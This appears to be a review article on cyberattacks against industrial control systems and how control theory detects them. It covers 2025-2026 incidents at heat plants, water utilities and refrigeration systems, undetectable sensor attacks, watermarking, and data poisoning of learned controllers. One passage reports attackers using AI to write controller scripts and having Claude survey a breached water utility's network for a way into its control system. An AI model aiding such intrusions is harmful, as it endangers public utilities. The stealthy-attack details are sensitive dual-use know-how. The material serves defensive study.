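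CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how intruders stopped industrial controllers at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The staff restored operation quickly, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the staff first blamed the shutdown on a mistake by the contractor's engineers. CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. The intruders had locked the controllers with a password, given network devices unreachable addresses to slow the repair, and wrecked the device they had entered through, none of which a contractor's mistake would explain. Resetting the controllers during the repair erased their logs, which destroyed evidence. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant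 cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that in July 2026 the main attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service. CERT Polska does not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller plant.

Several US government warnings in 2026 concerned programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors. The FBI and six other agencies issued *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it in July. The advisory describes attackers who altered control programs and the data on operators' screens. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning. The advisory reports operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but describes no specific physical effect.

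The attacks on water utilities in July 2026 reached the physical process. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which cut operators off from their own equipment. The harm depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. The agencies add that outside firms installed similar network set-ups for several utilities, which may let attackers repeat one success elsewhere. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, reports that the attacks also led to boil-water notices.

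The most recent warnings concern refrigeration systems. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency said on 4 November 2026 that incidents had affected these systems in several member countries since 11 October. US agencies issued their own warning a day later. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) relays reports that supermarket chains had to destroy food after attackers raised temperatures. Raising the temperatures would also count as changing a physical process.

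Most of these recent attacks relied on little knowledge of the plant. The intruders could change settings or block access, often through default passwords or controllers connected directly to the internet. No public account shows them calculating how a plant would respond, which a covert or zero-dynamics attack would require.

### How far AI helps attackers

In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI to generate scripts against a widely used family of industrial controllers and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies say that using AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. They judge that the attackers were exploring targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption, but they report no physical damage from these scripts.

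AI can also help an intruder find a way from office computers to the plant. At a press briefing on 20 November 2026, the chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos described a break-in at a Mexican water utility that January (covered in Japanese in HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*). The attackers were already inside the office network when they had Anthropic's model Claude survey it. Claude found a device connected to the water control system and a login page protected by a single password, and identified this as a possible way in.

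Both cases involved information that was already within reach, since the scripts drew on public documentation and known weaknesses, and Claude worked from inside a network that people had broken into. The AI helped with software and networks, and neither account mentions it working out how the physical process would respond. So far, the documented effect is that more people can attempt the kinds of attack that require little knowledge and have already flooded sites and stopped a turbine.

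## When an attack can be detected, with a model and without one

A defender in a control room sees the commands sent and the readings received. After a given state and command, only some readings are physically plausible, and a model specifies which. Most detectors look for implausible readings.

### The residual test

With an exact model of the running example, a detector predicts the next reading as 1.2 x(t) + u(t). In normal operation, the residual r is the noise w, with variance 1. The detector raises an alarm when r² exceeds a threshold. With several sensors, r is a vector and the detector uses rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r instead, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residual in normal operation. This gives an error in a precise sensor more weight than the same error in a noisy one.

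If the noise is Gaussian, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) explains that the threshold then determines the false alarm rate exactly, so an engineer can choose a tolerable rate and look up the threshold. The table gives false alarm rates and their thresholds for the running example, at one step per second. The last two columns give the chance that a single step triggers the alarm when an attack has shifted the residual.

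| Threshold for r² | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Alarm if r shifts by 1 | Alarm if r shifts by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | 5% | 4,320 | 17% | 85% |
| 6.63 | 1% | 864 | 6% | 66% |
| 10.83 | 0.1% | 86 | 1% | 39% |

A lower threshold reduces the harm an attacker can do undetected, but staff who get 4,320 false alarms a day will stop reading them. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) studied this trade-off on 1,000 randomly drawn systems with bounded noise, where a high enough threshold rules out false alarms. Lowering the threshold below that level linearly reduces the bound on the harm from an undetected attack. With an estimator designed for the purpose, the threshold could often drop to three quarters of that level without causing many false alarms.

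### Stealthy and undetectable attacks

An attack is stealthy to a given detector if that detector does not flag it. Because detectors also raise alarms when there is no attack, *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) defines an attack as hidden if it leaves the alarm rate unchanged. A different detector may still expose such an attack.

An undetectable attack escapes every detector that works from the same readings. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave the standard condition for linear plants. Write y(x₀, g, t) for the readings at time t when the plant starts in state x₀ under the attack signal g. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ with

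y(x₁, g, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t.

The left side describes the attacked plant, and the right side describes a healthy plant that started from a different state. If both produce the same readings, nobody can tell from the readings which plant is running.

In the running example, such an attack adds an error to the sensor reading that starts at 0.1 and grows by 20% a step. The plant's own deviations also grow by 20% a step when nothing corrects them, so the false readings are exactly those of a healthy plant that started 0.1 further from its target. If the attack begins later, it shifts the residual by 0.1 once, which is too small to distinguish from the noise, and the residual then returns to w. The controller keeps the false reading near zero, so after 30 steps, when the error is about 24, the true state is about 24 away from its target in the other direction.

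The general test uses invariant zeros, which are growth factors s at which a nonzero state and an attack signal can evolve together while the sensors read zero throughout. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that undetectable attacks through a given set of components exist exactly when the plant, with the attacker controlling those components, has an invariant zero. In the running example with the sensor under attack, the zero is at s = 1.2. If a were 0.8, the zero would be at 0.8, and the undetectable error would fade by itself. If the attacker can change only the commands, the running example has no invariant zero, so a zero-dynamics attack on it is impossible. A second, protected sensor reading x would also remove the zero at 1.2.

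These results assume an attacker who knows the model and the full state. An attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and noise can also hide attacks that would otherwise be detectable. In the companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues designed a filter for a noise-free plant with a known starting state. Its residual is zero if and only if there is no attack, provided the attack is detectable. If the starting state is a guess, the filter needs time to settle and may miss an attack that fades at least as fast as the filter's own error.

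### What a model gives the defender

With a model, a defender can sometimes recover the true state as well as detect the attack, even while some sensors report false values. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved when this is possible for a noise-free linear plant with N sensors, up to M of which are attacked. The defender does not know which sensors are attacked, and those sensors may report any values. The state can be recovered if and only if it stays observable no matter which 2M sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings, followed over time, still determine it. They call this property 2M-sparse observability.

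The number is 2M because the defender has to rule out every other explanation of the readings. Suppose one explanation has M compromised sensors and the state x, and another has M different compromised sensors and the state x′. Only the sensors that are uncompromised in both explanations can distinguish them, and there may be as few as N − 2M. If these sensors give the same readings for x and x′, both explanations fit. Therefore, no method can guarantee the right state when half or more of the sensors are compromised.

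How many compromised sensors a system can tolerate depends on its dynamics and on what the sensors measure, as well as on how many sensors there are. Suppose a car's state is its position and speed, and it has two position sensors and ten speed sensors. If the position sensors disagree by 5 metres, the speed sensors cannot show which one is wrong, because speed does not reveal where the car started. One compromised sensor among the twelve can therefore make it impossible to recover the car's position. A mass on a spring is easier to protect. The spring's pull depends on position, so speed measurements over time also reveal position, and position measurements over time reveal speed. Any three such sensors are therefore enough to recover the state when one is compromised, whereas taking a median would require three sensors that measure the same quantity.

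Noise makes exact recovery impossible, but *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) bases an attack detector's guarantees on the same property. Checking the property requires testing every set of 2M sensors, which becomes slow for large systems.

Replay attacks need a different defence. In the running example, the controller computes its command from the reading alone, so an old recording is consistent with the commands it produces. After the first replayed step, the residual is old noise with its usual variance of 1. With a watermark, the controller adds a small random input e to each command and keeps a private record of e. A recording contains the response to earlier random inputs instead of the current ones, so both appear in the residual during a replay. With k = 0.79 and a watermark of variance 0.25, this raises the residual's variance from 1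 to 1.5, which the defender can detect at three standard deviations after about 72 readings. But the watermark also disturbs the plant when there is no attack, and raises the average of x² + u² from 1.95 to 2.69.

*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) extends watermarking to compromised sensors that send fabricated readings rather than replayed ones. Without a watermark, an attacker who controls a sensor and knows the control rule can calculate every command. The paper proves that with a watermark, any distortion the attacker adds to the process noise without being detected has essentially zero average power. This limit does not apply to the growing error described above, which leaves the noise unchanged and the watermark present in the altered readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues had proved more generally that whether undetectable attacks exist does not depend on any signal the defender injects,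 and that an attacker can design them without knowing that signal. Watermarks therefore work against attackers who lack a good model or cannot read the commands.

A moving-target defence keeps changing the system so that an attacker cannot rely on knowing its model. Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, vary some of the system's parameters at random, in a sequence that only the defender knows. In one version, the engineer attaches an extra system that responds to the plant without affecting its performance. For example, suppose the extra system reports z(t+1) = c(t) x(t) plus noise, where a secret generator sets c(t) to +1 or −1. A covert attacker who has moved x by 10, and hidden this from the main sensor, must also forge z. If the attacker guesses the sign wrong, the forged z is off by 20. An attacker who can read the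 true x and z could work out this one sign from a single step, so a serious design has to vary more parameters than one step's readings reveal.

According to *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017), this defence requires the engineer to be able to add parts that have changing parameters and whose behaviour depends on the plant's state, such as circuits with variable resistors or capacitors. The parameters need not change at every step, but the longer they stay the same, the more easily an attacker can identify them.

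A model may also help to tell an attack from a fault. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* that the two affect different parts of the input and output signals, and that detectors should also check an input residual, which is the difference between the actual command and the one the control rule prescribes for the estimated state. In the running example, a trusted device at the plant could check whether u + 0.79x is zero. The sum stays at zero if wear raises a from 1.2 to 1.4, but not if someone alters a command or a reading in transit. The check would also catch the growing error, because the device gets the reading before the attacker changes it. However, the check relies on the strong assumption that attackers cannot reach the device, and it needs a model to estimate any unmeasured states.

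### When the attacker has to learn the plant

Many of the attacks above require an accurate model, which an intruder on the network seldom has at first. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked how well an attacker can do by learning one. Their plant is the running example with b = 1. They assume the defender knows a exactly, because its engineers have had far longer to tune the controller. The attacker knows everything except a, and can observe and override all commands and sensor readings.

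The attack has two phases. For L steps the attacker only listens, and estimates a by least squares. Then the attacker cuts the controller off from the plant, sends the plant harmful commands, and feeds the controller readings V from an imitation:

V(t+1) = â V(t) + u(t) + fresh noise,

where â is the estimate. A watermark is no use here, because the attacker reads u and passes its effect on to the fake readings. What gives the attacker away is the error in â. The controller's residual is now (â − a) V(t) plus noise, and over a long record its variance settles at

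variance of w + (â − a)² × mean square of V.

If k = 0.79 and the attacker's estimate â is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the imitation has a closed-loop factor of 0.51. The mean square of V is then 1.35, and the error adds 0.0135 to a noise variance of 1. The measured variance of N residuals has a standard deviation of about √(2/N), so the defender needs roughly 100,000 samples before this excess reaches three standard deviations. The attacker needs to listen for only about 83 steps to reduce the standard error of â to 0.1.

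The variance test is a poor choice here, however. The residual contains 0.1 V(t), so it rises and falls with the previous reading. A defender who fits a line to the residuals against the previous readings would find that its slope of 0.1 is three standard deviations from zero after about 670 samples. In *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) derived the shortest average time in which any test can reach a decision with a given small probability of error. For this example, their formula gives about 1,000 steps at an error probability below 1%, which is a stricter standard than three standard deviations. They also showed that doubling the time an attacker stays hidden requires about twice as much listening.

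Khojasteh and colleagues ran 500 simulations with a = 1 and a test that accepted noise variances within 0.1 of the true one. A learning attacker that listened for eight steps succeeded more often than a replay attacker that recorded 20. One reason is probably that a looped recording repeats the same 20 noise values, whose variance often differs from the true variance by more than 0.1.

The defender can try to disrupt the attacker's learning by adding random noise to the commands. In another simulation, Khojasteh and colleagues added noise with a variance of 9 or 16, and the attacker's success fell as the noise grew. The noise also made control much worse. With a = 1 and k = 1, the performance measure x² + u², where lower is better, averages 2 per step without the added noise, 29 with a variance of 9, and 50 with a variance of 16.

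Added noise does not always help either. Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can speed up the attacker's learning, because it makes the state move more and so reveals more about a. For a least-squares attacker on the running example, doubling the mean square of the state halves the expected squared error of â but also doubles the mean square of the fake readings. These effects roughly cancel, so the expected trace in the residual stays at about 1/L. The signals for which Khojasteh and colleagues could prove a lower ceiling on the attacker's success instead hold the state closer to zero, so that it reveals less about a. These signals also require extra control effort.

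Noise works better once the attacker has stopped learning. If the attacker settled on 1.3 while the loop was quiet, a burst of random inputs with variance 9 raises the trace from 0.0135 to about 0.135, and the variance test then needs about 1,000 samples instead of 100,000. During the burst, the control cost of a healthy plant would rise from 1.95 to about 28.5 per step. Rangi and colleagues proved, for a class of control rules, that the minimum energy of the commands is inversely proportional to the time allowed for detection. They add that the controller has to keep that energy up all the time because the start time of an attack is unknown.

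All of this depends on the defender knowing the plant better than the attacker does. A defender who estimated the parameter *a* from 400 steps, with a probing signal of variance 0.25, has a standard error of about 0.09, so an unexplained slope of 0.1 in the residual could come from the attacker's error or the defender's own.

Mukherjee and Adetola (2021), in *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, studied the case where neither the designer nor the attacker initially knows the plant model. The designer excites the plant to learn a good controller, and the attacker eavesdrops on this experiment, when the signals reveal most about the plant. As a defence, they proposed adding a feedback signal inside the plant during the experiment, at an actuator the attacker cannot reach. In the running example, this signal could be −0.3x, and the attacker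 would then see a plant with a = 0.9. The designer measures the added signal and can account for it. Mukherjee and Adetola proved that the learning still finds the optimal controller for the original plant.

Suppose this attacker later tries a covert attack while the controller runs with k = 0.79. The attacker adds 1 to every command and subtracts the calculated effect from every reading. Ignoring noise, the state has moved by about 9.5 after ten steps, but the attacker subtracts only 6.5. The remaining error of about 3 is nearly three times the normal standard deviation of the readings, and it keeps growing to about 5. The camouflage increases the minimum amount of data the designer needs, from 85 independent measurements to 115 for a system with ten states and three inputs. The defence also needs a secure actuator, and a state that stays bounded while the extra signal is connected.

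Camouflage protects only the designer's experiment. Normal operation afterwards reveals less, because a fixed feedback leaves many combinations of a and b possible. But an attacker who can alter commands does not have to wait for the designer to experiment. In *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who started without a model and learned a noise-free motor's behaviour while staying within its alarm limits.

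### Detecting attacks from recorded data

A defender without a model can use recorded data for the prediction. In an earlier example, two recorded steps gave the command −1.2. The same steps imply that this input takes state 1 to state 0, so any other reading is suspicious. *Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems* (Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2020) builds a detector on this principle and proves that it has the same fundamental limits as a model-based one if the data are informative enough. The growing sensor error therefore remains undetectable. The result covers linear plants without noise.

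Data can also show how exposed a plant is. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) considers perfectly undetectable attacks, which leave no trace even at the start. For each sensor or actuator, it calculates the smallest number of components an attacker would have to control to carry out an attack of this kind that uses it. In the running example the number is two, because the attacker must control both the command and the reading, as in the covert attack. The calculation again assumes a linear, noise-free plant, and it needs persistently exciting inputs.

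When there is noise, the detector also has to learn how much variation is normal. *Direct vs Indirect Methods for Behavior-based Attack Detection* (2022) poses this problem for a stable plant and assumes that several earlier, attack-free experiments are available. It may be impossible to confirm from the records alone that those experiments were free of attacks, as Shinohara and colleagues showed for poisoned data.

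*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) presents an algorithm that defends a plant against replay attacks while still learning its model. The algorithm estimates the plant's parameters from current inputs and readings, and uses the latest estimates to design both the watermark and the detector. The watermark's random inputs are also needed for the estimation. The estimates converge to the true values with probability one, but the detector is unreliable during the early steps, while the estimates are still poor.

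### A general forecasting model as a detector

In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) propose a detector that needs neither a model of the plant nor training on the plant's data. It uses TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on billions of data points from many fields. They intend it as a second line of defence behind an ordinary model-based detector, and assume that the attacker knows the first detector completely but is unaware of the second.

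The detector works as follows:

1. During a warm-up period, it stores readings until TimesFM has enough history to forecast from.
2. During a further period without attacks, it compares each forecast with the next reading and estimates the covariance matrix of the errors.
3. From then on, it applies the chi-squared test to each new forecast error. Readings that trigger an alarm do not enter the history, so that they cannot spoil later forecasts.

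The first test used a simulated mass on a spring, with three sensors and a target false alarm rate of 0.5%. The detector used 50 past readings as its history and 20 errors to estimate the covariance. In normal operation it gave false alarms 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the model-based detector. In a replay attack on all three sensors, it raised alarms consistently from 20 steps after the attack began. The model-based detector raised alarms for only three steps, and an operator could have dismissed them.

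Anand and colleagues also derived the attack that biases the state estimate most while barely changing the first detector's alarm rate. During this attack, the first detector's alarms were indistinguishable from its usual false alarms, but the TimesFM detector caught the attack.

The second test, on a standard simulated grid with 14 nodes and 34 readings of frequencies and power flows, gave similar results. During a replay, the model-based detector raised alarms only at first, while TimesFM raised them throughout. During the attack designed to evade the model-based detector, that detector raised no alarms, while TimesFM detected the attack in every trial. In the replay experiment, TimesFM's false alarm rate was somewhat above target. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the short attack-free period, which gave the detector 200 samples to estimate the 595 distinct entries of a covariance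 matrix for 34 readings.

A forecaster suits both plants, whose readings follow smooth, regular patterns, but not the running example under good control, whose readings are mostly fresh noise. TimesFM also receives the readings but not the commands, so it could not be used to check whether a reading responds to a watermark. It forecasts each sensor separately, so it does not model how the sensors move together.

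The same caution applies to replacing false readings with the forecasts. Feeding TimesFM's forecasts to the state estimator after an alarm reduced the average error over 20 trials on a spring with a single sensor, where sparse observability rules out guaranteed recovery. That spring had no process noise, so its past largely determined its future. In the running example, noise would give the true state a standard deviation of about 9 after ten steps without a genuine reading, however good the forecasts were.

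In the most demanding test, the attacker could submit trial signals to the second detector, see how it responded, and refine the attack over 20 rounds. On the single-sensor spring, an attack designed to evade only the first detector moved the estimated state by 0.637. When the attacker had to evade both detectors, the average shift fell by a factor of 91, to 0.007.

The result is promising, but it comes from ten trials with one search method on one simple plant. A more patient attacker or a better search might find a larger deviation, and no theorem bounds its size. Anand and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of such attackers to future work. The result also does not show that a forecaster beats a good model. Without process noise, the spring's earlier readings determine its later motion, so an exact model that predicted from those readings would also have exposed a deviation of 0.637.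 That is more than 60 times the standard deviation of the sensor noise. The model-based detector missed it because its estimator kept adjusting to the latest readings, which the attacker controlled.

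## Attacks on the data a controller is learned from

Data poisoning means altering the data from which someone learns a controller or a model. It results in a badly designed controller, even if the readings that controller later receives are correct, whereas an attack on a running plant gives false readings to a well-designed controller. A detector that checks live readings can miss data poisoning because the attack ended before the controller existed. In the running example, a controller learned from poisoned data can drive the state ever further from its target while the residual remains ordinary noise, because the plant has not changed.

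Control researchers began studying data poisoning only recently. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), which claims to be the first analysis of the subject, found in experiments that even very small changes to the data can make the resulting controller much worse. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) showed that an attacker can considerably shift the least-squares estimate of a plant while the altered data still pass statistical tests. It suggested watermarking or encrypting the data as countermeasures.

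### A shift that defeats every linear controller

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) contains the strongest result so far. A designer applies a persistently exciting input to a noise-free linear plant with state matrix A, and records the inputs and the full state. An attacker then replaces the recorded states with false ones, chosen so that the data fit a plant with state matrix A + δI, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a number. The designer picks a gain K that stabilises this apparent plant and applies it to the real one. If |δ| ≥ 2, the real loop is unstable whichever K the designer picked.

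With the feedback u = −Kx, the apparent loop has the matrix A + δI − BK and the real loop has A − BK. Subtracting δI from a matrix lowers each eigenvalue by δ, so every eigenvalue λ of the real loop equals μ − δ, where μ is an eigenvalue of the apparent loop. The designer chose K so that |μ| < 1. Therefore |λ| ≥ |δ| − |μ| > 2 − 1 = 1, and the real loop amplifies deviations in every direction.

In the running example, δ = 2 makes the plant appear to have a = 3.2, so the designer must choose k between 2.2 and 4.2. The real factor 1.2 − k then lies between −3 and −1, so the state changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude.

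The threshold is 2 because no fixed gain can stabilise every plant in a range of values of a that is 2 or more wide. If the real and apparent values of a differ by less than 2, some gains stabilise both plants, and Digge and colleagues proved the same for larger systems. But the designer doesn't know which gains those are. The table shows the results when the designer minimises the average of x² + u² for the apparent plant.

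| Shift δ | Apparent a | Gain k chosen | Real factor 1.2 − k | Real average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.8 | −0.46 | 1.66 | unbounded |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | unbounded |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.84 | −0.64 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.92 | −1.72 | unbounded |

A shift of −1 destabilises the plant here, though about −0.82 would be enough. An attacker who knows the designer's method can therefore use a smaller change than one who wants to defeat every possible design.

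The attacker does not need to know A, B or the design method, unlike in a covert or zero-dynamics attack. In the earlier two-step record, the state went from 1 to 1.2 to 2.44 under the inputs 0 and 1. The poisoned record would be 1, 3.2 and 11.24, and the attacker could calculate it from the true record alone.

Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, using 15 recorded steps and δ = −2. The design software reported success because the apparent loop was stable, but the real loop was unstable, with all four eigenvalues above one in magnitude. Moderate measurement noise did not change this outcome. With stronger noise, the attacker needed a larger shift.

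### What has to be true for the attack to work

The attacker must be able to alter the records of every state. The running example has only one state, and protecting its records would prevent the attack. In a larger plant, an attacker who can alter only some of the records cannot produce the uniform shift, but a cruder change may still be harmful.

The theorem also assumes a linear plant and a fixed linear controller. A nonlinear plant is not necessarily safer. With the small cubic term from an earlier example, the real plant under k = 2.92 follows −1.72x − 0.01x³, which diverges faster than the linear plant. A controller that keeps learning from untampered readings has a better chance of avoiding this, because it would soon detect that its predictions differ from the readings by 2x.

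Finally, the attack works only if the designer cannot check the records independently. One clean trial would expose it. Starting from x = 5 with no input, the real plant moves to about 6, whereas the poisoned record predicts 16, a difference of ten standard deviations of the noise. An engineer who knows that the real plant is stable without control could also reject the record, because a shift of 2 or more in either direction makes a stable plant look unstable. In the reactor simulation, the false states also visibly diverged from the true ones after a few steps.

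More careful attacks can get past such checks. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) considered a designer who tests whether the data fit any model compatible with prior knowledge, and an attacker who knows the plant, the test and the design method. In a simulated suspension system, poisoning raised the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the real loop from 0.924 to 2.674, while the test's anomaly score stayed practically zero. The test was lenient because it accepted any linear model. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues showed that poisoned operating data can also leave a controller with a hidden weakness that something in its surroundings later activates. A short trial of the finished controller can miss such a weakness.

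### The limits of unprotected records

Shinohara and colleagues studied partly protected records and found that better software mostly cannot find tampering in the data themselves. In their setting, the inputs and the records of some sensors are in protected storage, and the attacker can change the other records at will. The designer knows which records are protected, but not the plant's matrices.

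Suppose the running example has a second sensor that reports c times x, and the designer doesn't know c. The first sensor's record is protected, but the second's is not. In the stored data, the second record is exactly twice the first. This could mean that c is 2 and nobody touched the data, or that c is 3 and an attacker subtracted the first record from the second. The stored numbers are identical in both cases, so no test on them alone can certify that they are clean. A test may still catch tampering that fits no plausible plant.

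Adding sensors does not solve this problem. Sparse observability lets a designer recover the state despite a compromised sensor, but only if the designer knows C, and therefore what each sensor should report. When C is unknown, ten sensors may give ten different multiples of x even if none is compromised. Knowing that the attacker altered at most one record does not help either, because each of the two explanations above involves at most one altered record.

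Shinohara and colleagues also proved that unprotected records cannot improve a worst-case guarantee. For any plant that fits the protected records, an attack could account for any difference between the unprotected records and the plant's true measurements, so the unprotected records cannot rule that plant out. The result assumes an attacker who knows everything and can make any change, which Shinohara and colleagues call unrealistic. A designer who believes that tampering is rare could still gain from the extra records on average.

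The designer also cannot guarantee a hard safety limit without knowing c. If the second sensor measures a pressure that must stay below 10, for example, x = 4 is safe when c is 2 and unsafe when c is 3. Designers should therefore protect the records of every quantity that has a hard safety limit, even if this leaves less money for protecting other records.

### Rebuilding the record from clean measurements

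These limits apply to a designer who has only the stored data. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data*, had studied detection when part of the data is known to be clean. The later work gets its clean data from the running plant, in a method called Secure DeePC:

1. At first, the controller runs data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) with the protected records only. It adds a small random signal to each command and enforces safety limits only on the protected measurements.
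2. Once the live inputs have varied enough, the algorithm learns how recent inputs and protected measurements determine the other measurements.
3. It applies this relation to the protected records and so reconstructs what the unprotected ones should have contained. Any difference from the stored values reveals the tampering.
4. The controller then switches to ordinary DeePC with the reconstructed record and enforces all the limits.

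In the two-sensor example, a few live readings would be enough to find that c is 3. Multiplying the protected record by 3 gives the original second record, and comparing that with the stored second record reveals the subtraction.

Shinohara and colleagues proved that, after a finite time, the method performs as well as predictive control with an exact model. The proof assumes that the protected measurements determine the whole state over time, that the live measurements are free of tampering and noise, and that the optimisation has a solution at every step after the switch.

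Secure DeePC was tested on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but the attacker had subtracted the position record from the velocity record. Ordinary DeePC, with the usual penalties for noisy data, diverged in all 20 trials. DeePC using only the protected records followed the target well but broke the speed limit, which it could not take into account. Secure DeePC broke the limit slightly at the start and then respected it.

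The random signal in these trials never exceeded 0.0001, compared with a force limit of 5. A signal this small is enough only because the simulation has no noise to mask its effect. With noise, the controller would have to disturb the plant more or wait longer, and the reconstruction would no longer be exact. The assumption that live measurements are untampered is more worrying, since an intruder who can alter stored records may also be able to reach the network that carries new ones. Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks on both stored and live data to future work.

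### Learning from data that are mostly clean

Another approach is to assume that the attacker corrupts only a minority of the data. Suppose the running example has no ordinary noise and the designer knows b. Each clean step then gives (x(t+1) − u(t)) / x(t) = 1.2 exactly. If seven steps give 1.2 and three attacked steps give 3.2, their average is 1.8 but their median is still 1.2. For plants with many states, the counterpart of the median is the l₁-norm estimator, which minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) proved that this estimator recovers the true matrix exactly under arbitrary attacks if the probability of an attack at each step is below one half. If the attacks satisfy a symmetry assumption, recovery is exact for any probability below one.

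The attack of Digge and colleagues alters the whole record, so neither a median nor this estimator helps against it. In the running example, every step gives 3.2 after the attack. The estimator addresses a different attack, in which the attacker pushes the plant itself at random moments while the designer records its true response.

The problem is harder when sensors show only part of the state, because each attack also affects later readings. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (Kim and Lavaei, 2025) gave the first guarantee for this case, but required attacks to become rarer as the designer asked for a more accurate model. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) removed this requirement, giving an error bound for every fixed attack probability below one half. An accurate estimate can still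 require a lower probability if disturbances fade slowly. The limit for an accurate estimate is one half when half of a disturbance remains after each step, but falls to 10% when 90% remains.

The method relies on physical protection that confines attacks to a few known channels. The designer must also know C, and each new attack signal must change the sensor readings in a way that earlier attack signals could not have. The algorithm uses this change to flag attacked steps, keeps only readings that follow a long enough run of clean steps, and fits the model to those readings by ordinary least squares.

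Kim and Lavaei simulated a network with 100 states and ten observers, each measuring ten states. With attacks at 10% or 30% of the steps, their estimator was more accurate than least squares. They tested the filtering on the 10% case. Errors were small when they required nine clean steps in a row, but not when they required only seven.

Such strict filtering discards a lot of data. With attacks at 10% of the steps, about 39% of nine-step windows are clean. At 30%, about 4% are clean, which would leave roughly 100 of the 2,500 recorded steps to estimate 90 coefficients for each sensor. The simulation also had no ordinary noise, so the filter could treat a relative residual above one millionth as a sign of an attack.

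*Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) bounds the error in a plant model estimated from stored data when an attacker can rewrite a small fraction η of separately recorded experiments. The method divides the experiments into groups, estimates the plant from each group and takes a kind of median of the estimates. The error bound includes a term proportional to √η, which more data does not remove. The tolerable fraction can be far below one half because it shrinks with the square of the plant's dimension. These limits are a reason to store the records of different experiments in separate places, so that one break-in corrupts only a few of them.

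### Deceiving an attacker who learns

Defenders can use the same idea against attackers who learn from data. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who does not know the plant records its behaviour to work out the most damaging attack. The defender knows the plant and temporarily adds a feedback signal that changes how it behaves. The attacker then learns the best attack on the altered plant, and the defender designs the change so that this attack is weak against the real plant. Mukherjee and Adetola's earlier camouflage defence also hides the true dynamics, but the 2025 method steers what the attacker learns as well.

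Because the plant's actual behaviour changes, the deception works whatever learning algorithm the attacker uses. Fotiadis and colleagues confirmed this for two algorithms on a simulated aircraft. When the attacker's objective penalised strong attacks only lightly, the attack learned without deception made the aircraft unstable, while the one learned under deception did not. When the penalty was heavy, the learned attack was mild even without deception, so deception made little difference. The defender needs an accurate model and at least a rough idea of the attacker's goal. An attacker who kept learning after the extra feedback stopped could correct the mistake.

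Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead poison the measurements that an eavesdropper records. They trained 30 neural networks to predict a simulated electric motor, calculated which small changes to the measurements would most increase the networks' errors, and added them just after each change in target speed. An attacker's network trained on the poisoned data made larger errors than one trained on data with equally strong random noise. The poisoning also degraded a standard identification method that does not use neural networks.

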